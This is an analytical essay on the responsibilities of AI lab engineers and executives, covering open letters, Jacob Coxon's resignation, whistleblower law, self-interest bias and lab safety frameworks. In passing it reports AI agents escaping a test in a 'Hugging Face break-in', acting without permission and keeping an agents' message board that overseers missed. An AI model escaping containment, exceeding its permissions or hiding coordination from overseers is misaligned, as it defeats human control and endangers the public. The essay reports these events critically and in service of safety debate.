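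OpenAI had already backed down over Kokotajlo's shares after press coverage, so the letter didn't cause that. Its main achievement was probably to describe a gap in the law that legislators then tried to fill. California passed a law protecting some AI employees the following year, and senators proposed a federal one. The signatories got some of the means to warn that they had asked for.

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, employees of the leading AI companies published a second, much bigger letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They warned that AI systems might soon automate AI research and improve faster than people could understand or control. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" needed to pace this development deliberately, but didn't yet ask anyone to slow down.

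*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the list posted on the first day, lists 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. Of the total, 533 worked at Anthropic and 330 at OpenAI. Most of the letter's signatories weren't executives or business staff, but a few recruiters and salespeople signed, as did Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Anthropic and OpenAI both officially endorsed the letter, according to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026). Figures quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* show that only about 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's had signed by the evening of the first day, though a much larger share of the best-known researchers had.

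They turned to the government because a company that slows down alone may lose ground to a less careful rival, whereas a government can hold all companies to the same rules and check that they comply. This is a good reason to want government to act, but a weaker reason for engineers and executives to do nothing in the meantime, because they can make their own tests safer without anyone's permission. Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that warns of extinction from AI, complained that the wording was far too soft. He wrote that a bridge would be closed immediately if experts disagreed as much about its safety.

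The letter showed that people at rival companies agreed on something, and it made slowing down easier to discuss. It may also have influenced what companies did. OpenAI and Anthropic both took steps to pause training while they investigated what their models had done without permission, and Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*, describes this as partly a response to the letter and the worries behind it. The break-in probably mattered more. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that it had forced the company to pause training (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026) and that the industry might have to pace AI development. On 28 August OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released. This was consistent with the letter, which had asked only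 for the ability to slow down later.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, who had signed the July letter, went further on 8 September and announced on X that he was resigning. He was a 27-year-old researcher in pre-training, the first and largest stage of building a model, and had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He said he was leaving because both companies were racing towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, and "gambling with our lives". Nolan reports that he thought OpenAI's staff hadn't taken the stakes seriously enough. Anthropic's staff understood them, he wrote, but believed they had to reach superintelligence first because no rival would be as responsible. He urged other researchers to call for different conditions instead of quietly carrying on with their work.

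Coxon told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but that he expected the pressure to make it cut corners. He left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, so he had nothing to gain by making the company's technology sound powerful, although he still had shares in OpenAI. He had no duty to speak under De George's test, because he had no documented evidence of a specific danger. Davis's account might give him one, if he was right that the race is a serious wrong and that his work contributed to it.

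The replies from colleagues were more unusual than the resignation. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic didn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. He put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years above 10%. Marks, writing in a personal capacity, agreed that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction. He said companies carried on because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. Joe Benton, another Anthropic safety researcher, called Coxon's account broadly accurate. All three still worked at Anthropic when they wrote this, which suggests that employees can sometimes warn the public without resigning, though it doesn't show that they could have revealed a botched experiment as safely.

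The writer Cal Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, found the replies more shocking than the resignation. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reports that others called Hubinger's post a public relations blunder, or marketing ahead of Anthropic's planned public share sale. The marketing theory doesn't explain why a company would want its own head of alignment science to say it has no plan. A Fortune column (2026) made the fairer complaint that the post left the public anxious and unsure what to do next.

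Coxon's post had more than 100 million views within days, whereas a similar one by Jan Leike, who resigned from OpenAI in 2024, had 6.1 million. Within about 48 hours Senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell", and a former Treasury minister in Britain had called for an international treaty. But Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, points out that large numbers of Americans had already turned against AI data centres that year, and that ideas can spread simply because people keep seeing them. The size of the audience is therefore not evidence that Coxon was right, or more right than Leike. The politicians' alarm also didn't stop any research that week. Coxon could warn people, as the Franck Report did, but others had to act.

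### Whether working there is itself wrong

Coxon's appeal raises the question of whether researchers should work at these companies at all. The argument against is that an engineer who believes her employer's project has a 10% chance of killing everyone is helping to impose that risk on billions of people who never agreed to it. Nobody would accept an aircraft engineer's defense that his plane had a 10% chance of crashing but a rival's was worse.

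The main defence is that the rival really would be worse. If someone is going to build superintelligence anyway, it may be better for careful people to build it first. Careful people also need access to the most advanced systems to study their dangers, and if they leave, they lose their influence over those who stay. The week Coxon resigned, Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI, joined its board and safety committee. He shares many of Coxon's fears and expects people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if they build it without better alignment methods, but he evidently thought he could do more about this from inside the company.

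One problem with the defence is that every company can use it, but they can't all be the most careful. If each speeds up because it distrusts the others, they may all take more risk than any of them wanted. The defence is also convenient for people whose careers depend on it, though that doesn't make it false. The critics' argument, meanwhile, depends heavily on the 10% figure. An engineer who honestly thinks the danger is tiny and the likely benefits large isn't doing what they accuse her of, even if she is mistaken.

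What she does there also matters. Making models more capable adds to the race fairly directly. Testing containment or reporting on failures may reduce the danger, although her presence can also make the company look safer than it is. I find it hard to condemn an engineer who does this safety work, provided she would speak up if it were ignored. Capability work is harder to justify if she shares Hubinger's estimate, and "someone else will do it" isn't enough to justify it.

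### What the law protects

The law may not protect an engineer who does warn of a danger. The United States has no single whistleblower law. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) explains that federal law protects government employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to the public, but generally protects private employees only when they report particular kinds of wrongdoing. Most state laws cover only reports of illegal conduct, though New York's is an exception. Suppose an OpenAI engineer had foreseen the Hugging Face break-in and told a government agency that the test was unsafe. Running an unsafe test may not have been illegal, so it is unclear whether OpenAI could lawfully have dismissed her for reporting it.

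California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, fills part of this gap. It bars developers of the most advanced models from retaliating against certain employees who report a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. These employees may report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to the person who made the report, explaining what they are doing about it.

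The protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A pre-training researcher such as Coxon would probably not qualify, nor would an engineer who came across a danger in another team's records. The danger must also meet the act's threshold of mass casualties or $1 billion in damage, which an engineer may be unable to judge while a test is still running. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticised late amendments that narrowed eligibility and weakened the safeguards. Other employees still have California's general protection for reporting violations of the law, but dangerous research may not break any law.

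Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced a broader federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, in May 2025. It would protect AI employees who report a substantial and specific danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if nobody has broken the law. They would only need to reasonably believe that the danger exists, and could report it inside or outside the company. The imaginary OpenAI engineer would have had a much better case if the bill had been in force.

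Even a good whistleblower law would leave an engineer at risk, because she would have to show that her employer punished her for giving a warning. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a safety executive weeks after she objected to a product launch. The company denied that her objections were the reason and gave another, which she disputes. Outsiders can't tell who is right, and other employees may conclude that it is safer to keep quiet.

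The Senate sent Chuck Grassley's bill to its Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions, and 22 groups wrote to the chairman in support, according to *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, published by Grassley's office. In June 2026 Grassley and Chris Coons, a Democrat, proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, this time covering contractors as well. Sayidali and colleagues considered this the proposal's best chance of reaching a vote, since Congress has to pass a defence bill. It was still a proposal in August, and its supporters will have to introduce it again if Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027.

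## Whether self-preservation distorts engineers' judgement

Even when the law protects an engineer who reports a danger, she still has to judge how serious it is. She has two personal stakes in the answer. Her survival interest is her wish not to die from what she helps to build, and her career interest is her wish to keep her job, pay, shares and standing. People call both self-preservation, which causes confusion because the two can conflict. If a test looks dangerous, her survival interest is a reason to stop it, while her career interest is usually a reason to let it run. Critics who say engineers are too self-interested to judge their own work mostly mean the career interest, while people who trust engineers to be careful because they want to live mean the survival interest.

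### "The builders would die too"

The reassuring argument is that the people who build AI will take enough care to stop it from killing everyone, because they would die too and people avoid doing what they expect to kill them. Some people say the same of chief executives, who would lose their own lives and everyone they love.

Rohin Shah, then a PhD student at Berkeley, made a more careful argument of this kind in August 2019. According to AI Impacts, a research group that interviewed him, he estimated a roughly 90% chance that advanced AI would not turn against humans and wipe them out, even without extra effort from the people most worried about the long-term future. He thought AI would probably develop gradually enough for people to correct it, and that researchers would fix safety problems instead of patching over them and carrying on. He called the estimate extremely rough.

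Human extinction would kill the people who build AI too, but most catastrophes would not. An AI system that escaped from a test and shut down hospitals in another country could kill thousands of people without endangering the engineer who ran the test, so her interest in her own survival gives her no reason to prevent it.

People also don't avoid dangers they don't believe in. In Field's survey of AI experts, those who worried least about catastrophe also knew least about the ideas of AI safety research. Asked how far they agreed, from 1 to 5, that catastrophic risks are overstated, respondents from industry averaged 3.57 and safety researchers 1.57. Working for a company can't explain much of this gap, because academics averaged 3.27. The groups were also small, with 18 people from industry and 10 safety researchers, and most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship on AI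 safety. Knowing little about safety research may make people less worried, or they may not read about it because they aren't worried. Either way, an engineer who thinks AI can't kill her has no reason to slow it down for her own survival. Companies probably also have staff who are less worried than average, because the most frightened people turn down the jobs or resign, as Jacob Coxon did.

Some engineers do believe in the danger but may not be able to prevent it, even if they want to be careful. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio points out in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* that nobody yet knows how to ensure that an AI at least as capable as humans behaves as its developers intend.

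The events of 2026 don't support Shah's prediction much either, since the OpenAI team that noticed the agents' message board didn't stop the work. But the team had little reason to think the message board would kill them, so this is evidence that researchers can leave a fault uncorrected, not that they would do so if they thought their lives depended on fixing it.

Finally, an engineer may think that the danger is real but that her own work adds almost nothing to it. Elon Musk, who had once called AI "far more dangerous than nukes", reasoned this way in June 2025 when he explained why he had stopped holding back. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, quotes him as saying that "it's happening whether I do it or not" and that he would rather be a participant than a spectator. Whether or not this reasoning excuses the work, it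 makes self-preservation a much weaker motive for quitting, because a person who wants to live has no selfish reason to give up a good job if leaving wouldn't make her any safer.

### An engineer with $2 million in shares

An engineer's interest in her own survival may weigh little against her financial interests. Suppose she holds $2 million in shares that will be worthless if her company's main project stops. If she values her own life at $10 million and the project adds a 1% chance of killing everyone, her expected loss from that risk is $100,000, a twentieth of what she would lose if the project stopped.

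Suppose an engineer alone could cancel a project that has a 1% chance of killing everyone, but would lose $2 million by doing so. If she values her own life at $10 million, cancelling spares her an expected loss of only $100,000, so if she is purely selfish, she will let the project go ahead. But if every life is worth $10 million, the expected loss to the world's eight billion people is $800 trillion. Nearly all of that is what economists call an externality, a cost that falls on people other than those who make the decision.

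She would let the project go ahead at much higher risks too. Her shares are useful to her only if she survives, and allowing for that, she breaks even at a risk of about 17%. Caring about her family makes less difference than one might expect. At a risk of 1%, she would have to care about roughly nineteen other people as much as herself for the expected loss to match the value of the shares.

Almost no engineer can cancel a project. If 500 researchers work on it and share responsibility for the risk equally, each is responsible for only 1/500 of it.

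| | The whole project | One researcher's part |
|---|---|---|
| Added chance that everyone dies | 1% | 0.002% |
| Expected loss to the engineer | $100,000 | $200 |
| Expected loss to everyone | $800 trillion | $1.6 trillion |

By resigning, she would give up $2 million to avoid an expected loss to herself of $200, or less if the company replaced her. But if she stayed, she would contribute $1.6 trillion to the expected loss for everyone combined.

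The valuation behind these figures has serious limits when applied to large risks. Ten million dollars is a typical American "value of a statistical life". In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023) uses it for a 40-year-old with perhaps 40 years left, which makes each year worth about $250,000. Economists can derive such figures from what people accept for small risks. If workers want an extra $1,000 a year to take a job with an extra 1-in-10,000 chance of dying, they value a statistical life at $10 million. That doesn't mean anyone would accept certain death for $10 million, or a 17% chance of it for $2 million, so the engineer's real breaking point is probably much lower.

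The $800 trillion figure is even stranger. It is several times the world's annual output, so nobody could pay it as damages or insure against it. People in poor countries can pay less to avoid risks, so valuing their lives the same as American lives is a moral decision rather than a measurement. The figure also treats extinction as eight billion separate deaths and leaves out the generations who would never exist. Jones makes a similar simplification, but acknowledges that many people consider a 10% chance of extinction worse than the death of 10% of the population.

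The example also leaves out any good the project might do for other people, which could be very large. But the total loss would far exceed the engineer's private loss even if the example's numbers were wrong. If she valued a stranger's life at only a ten-thousandth of her own, the expected loss to strangers would still be $80 billion, compared with $100,000 for herself.

### When the wish to live favours speed

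Self-preservation can also give engineers a reason to hurry. An engineer of 45 will probably die of something that medicine can't yet cure. If she thinks advanced AI would cure it, delay may seem as dangerous to her as the AI does.

Jones built two simple models of the trade-off between the benefits of AI and the risk of extinction. In the first, AI makes consumption (roughly, what people can afford to buy) grow by 10% a year, and each year of using it carries a 1% risk of extinction. Dividing the growth rate by the risk gives ten, so people should keep using AI until a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption. In the United States, a year of life is now worth about six times a year's consumption. This multiple rises as people get richer, because extra money matters less to them and they have more to lose by dying.

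How soon the multiple reaches ten depends on how fast extra money loses its value as people get richer, which economists measure with a coefficient of risk aversion. If the coefficient is 1, people should use the AI for 40 years, during which consumption grows 55-fold and humanity runs a one-in-three risk of extinction. If it is 2, they should stop after four and a half years, at a total risk of 4%. If AI carries a 2% risk each year instead of 1%, growth divided by risk is five, which is already less than six, so they shouldn't start.

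In Jones's second model, people run the risk once, at the beginning, and AI may also help them live longer. With a coefficient of 2 and no medical benefit, they should accept a risk of up to 4.9%. Infinite wealth would raise that only to 7.1%. But if AI halves the death rate, raising life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, the acceptable risk rises to 29%. With a coefficient of 3, halving the death rate raises it from 1.9% to 26.5%. Longer life has a larger effect than wealth because each extra dollar is worth less than the one before, whereas extra years of life are the same kind of good that extinction would take away.

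Another million dollars may do little for a well-paid engineer who already has several, so she has little reason to risk her life for it, but another hundred years of life might tempt her. Jones was asking what risk a whole society should accept, and he made up the yearly risks for illustration. But his models treat extinction only as each person's own risk of dying, so they describe a selfish engineer's interests about as well as they describe society's.

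The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, arrives at much higher numbers. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence could keep everyone's risk of dying as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching superintelligence today had a probability *x* of killing everyone, life expectancy would be (1 − *x*) × 1,400 years, which is more than 40 for any risk below about 97%. If superintelligence gave people only 20 extra years, the limit would be 33%.

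The 97% applies to a choice between launching now and never launching, and Bostrom doesn't recommend accepting such odds. When people can wait while safety research reduces the risk, many of his calculations favour waiting, though usually for less than ten years. He also considers that people value the first extra decades of life more than later ones. Few people, for example, would toss a coin to either double their remaining years or die immediately. Accounting for this preference makes the best waiting times somewhat longer.

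Bostrom expects safety work to go fastest once the finished system exists and researchers can study it directly. In several of his scenarios, the best course is therefore to speed up the research and then pause before full use, which he summarises as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". An engineer who accepted this would have a selfish reason to hurry through the stage in which laboratory accidents happen.

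There are good objections to using this calculation as a guide. It counts only people who are alive now. In a discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong, a critic expected people to quote it as vague support for acceleration, and Bostrom replied that he wouldn't argue that its point of view was the correct one. The calculation also relies on superintelligence to defeat ageing. Bostrom accepts that the best launch date could be much later if other medical research did that first. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, calls arguing for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances. He is 58, so by Bostrom's reasoning he should be more impatient than a young engineer, but he fears that AI will kill him before he is 65. An engineer who rushes the research to save her own life also gambles with everyone else's, whether or not they want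 her to.

### Whether fear makes engineers too cautious

Bostrom's reasoning also suggests that fear could make an engineer too careful. People who are old or seriously ill may not live to see a late launch, and they have fewer years to lose if an early one goes wrong. People who are young, healthy and comfortable, as many AI engineers are, have less to lose by waiting. About 62 million people die every year. If AI really could prevent most of those deaths, an engineer of 28 who insisted on an unnecessary extra year of safety work would be protecting herself while tens of millions of people died who could have been saved.

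Stopping can also backfire. Bostrom warns that if a pause is badly planned, less careful developers might continue the work elsewhere, or people might pause too early, see no benefit and refuse to pause again when it mattered. Inside a company, an engineer who was afraid of a model might refuse to run the test that would have exposed its faults.

There is little sign that engineers are too cautious. Only 17% of Field's experts agreed that safety work often slows important progress and wastes time, and those in industry rejected the idea at least as firmly as the academics did. When Field asked how fast people should build AI that outperforms the best human scientists, 36% of industry respondents wanted more powerful systems as fast as possible, compared with 23% of all respondents. These percentages represent only a handful of people, but they fit with Deng and colleagues' finding, based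 on practitioners' accounts, that companies usually gave safety and fairness work a low priority.

The harm from overcaution also depends on what the engineer is deciding. A false alarm about one test wastes a few hours or days, which is worth accepting if a real alarm might save many lives. Mistakenly halting a whole line of research could do far more damage, but engineers can't usually make that decision alone.

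### Experiments on self-serving judgement

Researchers have studied the effect of career interest more directly, although with students and accountants instead of AI engineers. In *Creating Convergence*, Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997) gave 98 business students the same 27 pages about a collision between a car and a motorcycle, and randomly assigned each one to be the plaintiff or the defendant in a $100,000 lawsuit. The students guessed how much a judge had awarded after reading the same pages, and earned a reward for close guesses. Each plaintiff then had 30 minutes to settle with a defendant. Every five minutes without a settlement added $5,000 to each side's legal fees, and the outcome affected the students' course grades.

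In roughly half the pairs, the students read the file and began negotiating. The plaintiffs in these pairs guessed $21,783 more than the defendants on average, and 35% of the pairs failed to settle. In the other pairs, the researchers first told the students that people in disputes often overlook the weaknesses of their own case, and asked them to list those weaknesses. The average gap in these pairs was $4,676, and only 4% failed to settle.

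Just warning people about the bias doesn't seem to work. Babcock and colleagues report an earlier experiment in which people who knew about the bias expected their opponents to be biased but thought they were immune themselves. In *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, Babcock and Loewenstein (1997) traced the bias to the selective way people weigh information. They also found it in real negotiations between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania, so it isn't confined to students.

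An engineer who hopes that a run will continue may therefore sincerely find the test results more reassuring than a stranger would. Telling her to be objective probably won't help much. It might help to have her write down the best reasons for thinking the run unsafe before anyone approves it. The only evidence for this remedy is one classroom experiment with 49 pairs, but it would take only an hour or so to try.

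Auditors are a closer comparison, since they must make difficult judgements while working for someone who wants a particular answer. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, gave 139 auditors from a large accounting firm five cases that the accounting rules didn't clearly settle. They told half the auditors to imagine that the company in each case had hired them, and the other half that an outside investor had. The first group approved the company's accounting 29% of the time and the second 21%. Age and experience made no difference. The gap isn't huge, but the employer was imaginary and the auditors had reason to be on their guard. They had recently come from Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that had collapsed after a criminal conviction, and the study's consent form had "bias" in its title.

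In their second experiment, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman tested whether money caused the bias in advisers' judgement. They put 112 people into groups of four, each with a buyer, a seller and one adviser for each side. Everyone read the same information about a company for sale, which a panel of professors had valued at $14 million. Each adviser gave the researchers a private valuation and earned an extra $3 for coming within $3 million of the professors' figure. On average, the sellers' advisers valued the company at $17.6 million and the buyers' advisers at $9.8 million. Whether advisers received a fixed fee, a payment that depended on the sale price or the chance of future work made no significant difference. Advisers knew their role had affected them, but on average they admitted to a shift of less than $1 million.

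If this is true of AI engineers, taking away their shares wouldn't make them impartial, because working for one side is enough to bias people. But the advisers had only a few dollars at stake, so it would be rash to conclude that $2 million in shares has no effect. None of them feared for their lives either, so the experiment can't show how much a strong interest in surviving would counteract the bias.

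*Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) calls the process "moral seduction", because professionals are often unaware of how far a conflict of interest has compromised them. An engineer can therefore be honest when she says that a model is safe, even if her career has influenced what she believes.

### Daniel Kokotajlo's choice

When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he risked losing shares worth nearly $2 million by refusing to sign a non-disparagement agreement. The company later backed down, but he couldn't have counted on that when he refused.

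His interest in his own survival doesn't explain the decision. Suppose that speaking freely let him cut the risk of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point, which would be extraordinary for one person. If he valued his own life at $10 million, that reduction would be worth $10,000 to him. He must also have cared about other people, or about being able to say what he thought. Coxon also gave up his Anthropic shares. An argument that treats engineers as purely selfish can't explain either decision.

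Nobody can say how common such choices are, because employees who take the money and keep quiet don't make the news. An engineer's salary gives her a reason to stay silent while she works at a company, but an agreement like this one keeps that reason in place after she leaves, when she would otherwise be freer to speak.

These cases suggest that people should treat warnings and reassurances from engineers differently. An engineer who says that a test is safe is saying what suits her career. If she says it is dangerous, she may be wrong, but she probably isn't trying to protect the value of her shares. This is a reason to let engineers stop a test on their own authority while requiring someone else's agreement to continue it.

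### Whether managers would judge better

Distrust of engineers' judgement is a reason to let managers decide only if managers are less biased, and they may well be more so. Executives usually hold more shares than the engineers who work for them. A chief executive with $2 billion in shares has a thousand times as much money at stake as the engineer in the example but, like her, only one life to lose. Executives have also usually told investors and staff that the project is worth doing. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman note that people tend to adjust their beliefs to match positions they have already taken, so a chief executive may find it especially hard to see that the project has become too dangerous.

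In their third experiment, the buyers and sellers, who were in charge of the negotiation, also gave private valuations and could earn money for accuracy. Sellers said $18.39 million on average and buyers $11.01 million, a gap of about $7.4 million. Sellers' advisers said $16.49 million on average and buyers' advisers $11.27 million, a gap of about $5.2 million. The people in charge were therefore no less biased than their advisers, although they were volunteers playing a role and not real executives.

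Jones's work gives executives some defence, because if extra money matters less to the rich, a billionaire should be less willing than an ordinary engineer to risk death for more of it. But a longer life might tempt a billionaire as much as anyone, and Bostrom notes that people who take part in a successful AI launch may gain glory as well as profit. Musk was already one of the richest people in the world when he decided he would rather participate in AI development.

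Officials usually have no shares in the companies they oversee, which is an advantage, but their careers can also affect their judgement. A minister may want credit for economic growth, and a regulator may hope for a job in the industry. Career concerns can also make officials too cautious, because voters are more likely to blame them for allowing an accident than for delaying a cure by five years.

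For the bias to be smaller higher up, several things would have to be true of the people who decide:

- Their pay and reputation would have to depend less on the project than the engineers' do. A board member with a fixed fee and no shares might qualify, but a founder wouldn't.
- They would have to work for someone other than the people who want the project to continue, since a fixed fee alone didn't make the advisers in the experiment impartial.
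- They would have to see the evidence itself. If they see only a summary by engineers who hope to continue, they will inherit the engineers' bias and may add their own.
- They would have to answer to people who could be harmed, so that they had a reason to care about more than their own small part of the loss.

Few chief executives meet these conditions, and pressure from competitors gives them another reason to carry on. An independent board member or a government inspector could come closer to meeting them, but only if the company gave them full access to the evidence, either by choice or because the law required it.

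## Company leadership and internal safety procedures

A chief executive can be responsible for keeping a project safe even if they are a biased judge of it. Many people would give company leaders the main duty to prevent a catastrophe because leaders have the most power over the research. Several companies have written procedures that require their leaders to look at the evidence of danger before going ahead.

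### The argument for leadership

Jan Leike blamed OpenAI's leaders rather than its engineers when he resigned in May 2024. He had helped lead the company's work on controlling future superintelligent systems, and he wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. OpenAI had promised that work a fifth of the computing power it had secured by mid-2023, but Fortune reported around the time he resigned that the team never got close to that amount. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades AI companies on safety, also criticised executives. It found that leaders at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI reassured the public about safety while their commercial conduct and positions on legislation contradicted those reassurances.

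The argument for holding leaders responsible has four premises:

1. Company leaders control the schedule, the computing power, the staff and the releases, so they can make research safer or stop it.
2. They see the whole project, while each engineer sees only a part.
3. They take the largest share of the profit.
4. People who control a dangerous activity, can find out how dangerous it is and profit from it must keep it from harming others.

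It follows that company leaders must prevent their research from causing a catastrophe.

Premise 1 is largely true. In November 2026, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others. An engineer can refuse to work on a model but can't reassign 100 colleagues to safety work. Leaders' control is also limited, because they need investors' money and their employees' labour.

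Premise 2 is true only of what leaders could find out if they looked. The OpenAI leaders who handled the July 2026 alarm, for example, didn't know about the agents' message board. But a chief executive, unlike an engineer, can order anyone in the company to explain what they are doing. Premise 4 requires only that leaders be able to find out about a danger, so their ignorance in July doesn't weaken the argument much.

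Company leaders profit most from AI research, so it seems fair that they should do the most to control its risks. But the same profit gives them a reason to carry on when they should stop, which is a problem for anyone who wants to rely on them to prevent a catastrophe.

Premise 4 is hard to deny, since most people already apply it to the owners of mines and chemical plants. So the argument shows that leaders have a duty, but not that they will fulfill it. Whether anyone should rely on them depends on how well their companies' procedures work under pressure.

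### From a danger threshold to a signature

AI companies publish their internal safety procedures as safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous abilities a company tests for and what it does when it finds them. For example, a company might test whether a model it is training is very good at breaking into computers.

Before the tests, the company defines danger thresholds. The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, has two, "High" and "Critical". A model that reaches High needs safeguards before release, while one that reaches Critical needs them during development, even if the company never plans to release it, so the Critical threshold matters most for research accidents. For hacking, OpenAI defines a Critical model as one that, given only a general goal, can invent and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets.

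Some thresholds are much harder to define. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, includes one for models that automate AI research. A model crosses this threshold if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI doubles the pace of AI progress. Doubling the pace means making two years' progress in one. If computing power and algorithms each normally improve threefold in a year, normal progress is 3 × 3 = 9-fold a year, and double the pace is 9 × 9 = 81-fold. Anthropic revised this definition in April and again in July, and admits that the threshold has "proven difficult to operationalize".

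Staff then test the model. It is easier to show that a model has an ability than that it lacks one, because a model that fails a test might have passed with better instructions or more attempts. Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that some of its tests in 2024 did not use basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model. In February 2026 it concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold then in force for automating research, but said that ruling this out was becoming difficult and took more subjective judgement than it would like.

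The results go into a safety case, which is a written argument that the system is safe enough for a stated use, with evidence for each claim. For the hacking model, the company might argue that the model can't reach the internet, that monitors would notice if it tried, and that staff could stop it in time. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, proposes requiring structured safety documents before a company continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, a model practises tasks and learns from its scores. But OpenAI still treats full safety cases as an aspiration, because it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aircraft or nuclear power.

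Next, other people review the case. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of leaders from different parts of the company, does this. At Anthropic, internal experts draft a risk report and collect criticism from colleagues. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, then approve or reject the report. Naming the people who decide makes it harder for them to deny responsibility later.

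An engineer who thinks the decision was wrong needs a way to appeal it. Anthropic's staff can report a suspected breach of the policy, anonymously if they wish, to the Responsible Scaling Officer or to an executive who doesn't report to that officer. If the complaint is about the officer, they can take it to a board member. The board gets quarterly updates on these reports and prompt notice of any confirmed breach that creates a material safety risk. But this process only covers breaches of the policy, so an engineer who thinks the chief executive followed every rule and still made a reckless decision can't use it to force anyone to reconsider.

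The board is the final level of oversight. At OpenAI, the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees executives' decisions, so in principle it can catch a bad decision that everyone below has accepted.

### Who has the last word

The three leading companies all leave the ordinary decision to executives.

| | Who reviews the evidence | Who decides | What the board does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Internal experts, sometimes with outside reviewers | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Usually learns of the decision afterwards, but must approve some risk reports |
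| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Company leadership, which can reject the group's advice | A committee oversees the decisions |
| Google DeepMind | Internal reviewers of a safety case | A corporate body that the framework doesn't name | Unclear |

The Future of Life Institute recommended that OpenAI remove its leaders' power to override the Safety Advisory Group. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework requires a safety case when a model reaches a critical capability level, and leaves approval to whichever corporate body is appropriate. The institute could not establish whether anyone at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment independently of the executives.

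Anthropic makes one exception, when its leaders want to go ahead mainly because rivals' models create much of the danger anyway and one more would add little. The decision then needs approval from the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees hold no shares in the company. A second approval makes sense because a company under pressure would find this argument especially convenient. But the Responsible Scaling Officer interprets the policy, and so presumably also judges whether the argument played a big enough part to need the board's approval.

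Anthropic's reporting schedule is less reassuring for research accidents. The company publishes risk reports every three to six months. If it concludes that an internal model staff are already using is significantly riskier than earlier ones, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. Outsiders may therefore learn of a dangerous model weeks after staff began using it.

There is a reasonable case for giving executives the last word, because someone has to weigh a danger against the benefits of the research, and a committee that is blamed only for accidents might refuse too much. But this argument better supports letting executives stop work alone than letting them continue it alone. *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on an early version of the framework, proposes that four separate groups must all agree before work continues past a danger point, and that each should be able to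 halt work immediately in an emergency. The commentary concedes that a company that isn't committed to such a rule could easily ignore it.

### OpenAI's pauses and the shelved model

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, a model it hadn't yet released. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required, and had paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security rules.

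OpenAI had already restricted its research after the Hugging Face break-in. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, explains that the company stopped running its most advanced models in research wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then restored each kind of work only after checking it. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and held back its largest planned run. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company had also moved resources towards safety. The new monitoring alone used about 20% as much computing power as the models it monitored.

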